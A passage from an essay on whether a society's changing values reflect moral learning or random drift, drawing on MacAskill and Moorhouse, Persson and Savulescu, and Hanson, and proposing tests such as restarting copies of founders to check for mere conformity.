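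The society's change would be less worrying if careful thought eventually led every mind to the same values, because its members would either have discovered something or have made a mistake that further thought would correct. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines this hope. It reports that a surprising number of readers of early drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

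There are some good reasons for this optimism. Moral disagreements are often about facts, as when two people differ over euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could settle many of these factual disagreements and simulate what each person would think after millions of years of reflection. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good.

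MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this agreement goes very deep, because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. The agreement lasts only while people have shared needs left to meet. Suppose one person thinks that only pleasure matters in the end, and another thinks that only getting what one wants matters. Today, both want to cure malaria. If they could design lives from scratch, the first might choose constant bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider almost worthless.

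People also agree because disagreeing can get them into trouble. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so what began as submission seems to have become sincere belief.

Nobody has yet done much moral reflection, and more of it might drive people with similar values far apart, especially if they edit their minds or consult advisers with different training. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place in directions ten degrees apart will be less than two metres apart after walking ten metres, but 17 miles apart after walking 100 miles. Even two committed utilitarians, who both want to maximise happiness, might disagree about which experiences are the happiest and which kinds of brain should have them.

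The society may have lost friendship this way. When people needed others to nurse them through illness, even those who only found their friends useful had a reason to keep them. Minds that can restart from a backup do not need nursing, so only those who love their friends still have a reason to keep them.

Even if everyone agreed about what was best, they might not do it. A man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that after endless reflection he would give the money to strangers, but he buys the present anyway. Wealth doesn't seem to make people very generous either. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return.

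### What trade could save

MacAskill and Moorhouse have more hope for bargains between people who still disagree. A rich collector who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them, because their owners would rather have the money. Similarly, suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought has suggested a similar arrangement with AI systems that pursue the good, in which present values would govern nearby space and the AI systems would use distant regions to create as much value as possible.

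Trade could prevent much of the loss in our example society if even a few members still cared. Suppose 1 per cent of its minds, with 1 per cent of its income, want every mind to be conscious and happy, and the rest are indifferent. If this would add 0.1 per cent to everyone else's costs, the minority could cover it with about a tenth of their income. If only biological people still cared, they would have to make the offer. If nobody with any property cared, there would be no deal. So it may be much worse for a value to lose its last few supporters than for its support to fall from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent.

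Some disagreements leave much less room for trade. Two sects that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship will satisfy both. Two sides may also gain little from trade if each would use every galaxy for its own very specific purpose.

Threats could make matters worse than if nobody had bargained. Minds in the society that still cared about the weak would be easy to threaten, just as people with frail dependants are. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. They add that trade cannot help a good value that nobody in power holds, and that a majority may ban things that only a minority wants.

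After studying these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, provided humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent of what it could be. The estimate is based on his judgement about how often people would agree, trade and make threats.

### Whether past progress promises more

Some people expect values to improve because they have improved in the past. Over the last few centuries, many countries have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and become democracies. Even most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If people's values improved because they became wiser and better educated, perhaps the improvement will continue.

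But pure drift would also look like progress to the people at the end of it. In the random-walk model, a society's present values are typically much further from those it held 1,000 years ago than from those it held 100 years ago. If its members judge the past by their present values, their society will seem to have been moving closer to the truth, even though every step was random. To people at the start, the same walk would look like a long decline. The society's historians could also tell a story of progress, and count the end of friendship as a liberation. In the *Transcript of EP 235* of The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson says a change in values usually ends a fight between factions, and that the winners tell everyone why they should be pleased. He asks how much we can trust those stories.

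The improvements may still have been real. A mathematician also judges old proofs by modern standards, and may well be right that they contain mistakes. There are good reasons to think slavery was wrong, such as what it did to slaves, and they do not depend on when the person giving them was born. But we would approve of our current values whether we had reached them by learning or by drift, so our approval is no evidence that history tends towards better values.

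Real progress might also stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal values may have spread by historical luck, because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that resembled each other found it easier to trade and avoid war. None of these explanations would give much reason to expect progress if human labour had no economic value. The record is also mixed by some moral standards. People who think it good to create happy lives could regret that the US birth rate fell below four children per woman, since the country would otherwise have more than a billion people today. Factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year.

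Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, dispute another reason for optimism. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that the best futures are much more likely than the worst, because people sometimes do good for its own sake but hardly ever do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this difference in motives, but reply that harming people is much easier than helping them. Most drivers could kill a crowd of people on any day, but could not save as many. People who favour themselves and their families may therefore do enormous harm by accident, or as a side effect of getting what they want. The society could likewise destroy its weakest members without malice, because it wanted their computers.

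Persson and Savulescu agree with MacAskill that values can lock in, but they do not expect concern for the distant future to be one of those values, because it is too abstract to move most people. They also warn that if a society locked in only tolerance, so that it could still correct its mistakes, intolerant groups might grow until they took over. They propose making people less partial to themselves and those close to them, partly by biological means. But that would be a large change of values too, so people would need some way to tell whether it was an improvement.

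### Telling learning from drift

If a society has learned something, people who held the old view should accept the new one once they have heard the whole case, as Aristotle might have done. Other evidence can also help show whether a society has learned.

| What an observer finds | If the society learned | If it drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Its members prefer their present values to their old ones | Expected | Expected |
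| Its founders come to agree after hearing the full case | Likely | Unlikely, unless they merely conform |
| Separate societies in different circumstances reach the same view | Likely | Unlikely |
| Its members treat those who cannot protest or repay them better than before | Likely, if the old treatment was wrong | A matter of chance |

Agreement is good evidence only if the societies reached it independently. If ten isolated societies each drifted to yes or no on some question with equal chance, all ten would agree only 1 time in 512, so agreement would strongly suggest that something other than drift caused it. It would be much weaker evidence if one of them had pressed the others to agree, as Britain did when it pushed other countries to abolish slavery. Societies with similar economies might also agree because the same values made them all rich.

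How a society treats those who cannot protest is useful evidence of whether its values have improved. Much past progress happened because groups that suffered discrimination marched, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens cannot do that, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain. If a society improves its treatment only of those who can make trouble, it may be responding more to their power than to a better understanding of right and wrong.

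The founders would need time to hear the full case for a change in values. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. If the society had stored copies of its founders, it could restart them and give them a subjective century to catch up. But after a century among minds without friends, they might give up friendship just to fit in.

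To check for this, someone could restart 200 copies of a founder and send half of them to another society that still valued friendship. If 90 of the 100 copies in each place came to agree with their hosts, they would probably just have conformed. If 90 of the 100 in each place decided that friendship did not matter, even where their hosts valued it, arguments or experience had probably changed their minds. The woman would then have some reason to take the new view seriously, although every copy might have made the same mistake.

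Nobody could run this test once no society valued friendship. Persson and Savulescu quote MacAskill's observation that people can always give up something they have preserved, but cannot get back something they have destroyed. So a society unsure whether it had learned or drifted would have good reason to preserve some communities that still lived by its old values, even if most of its members no longer saw the point of those values.
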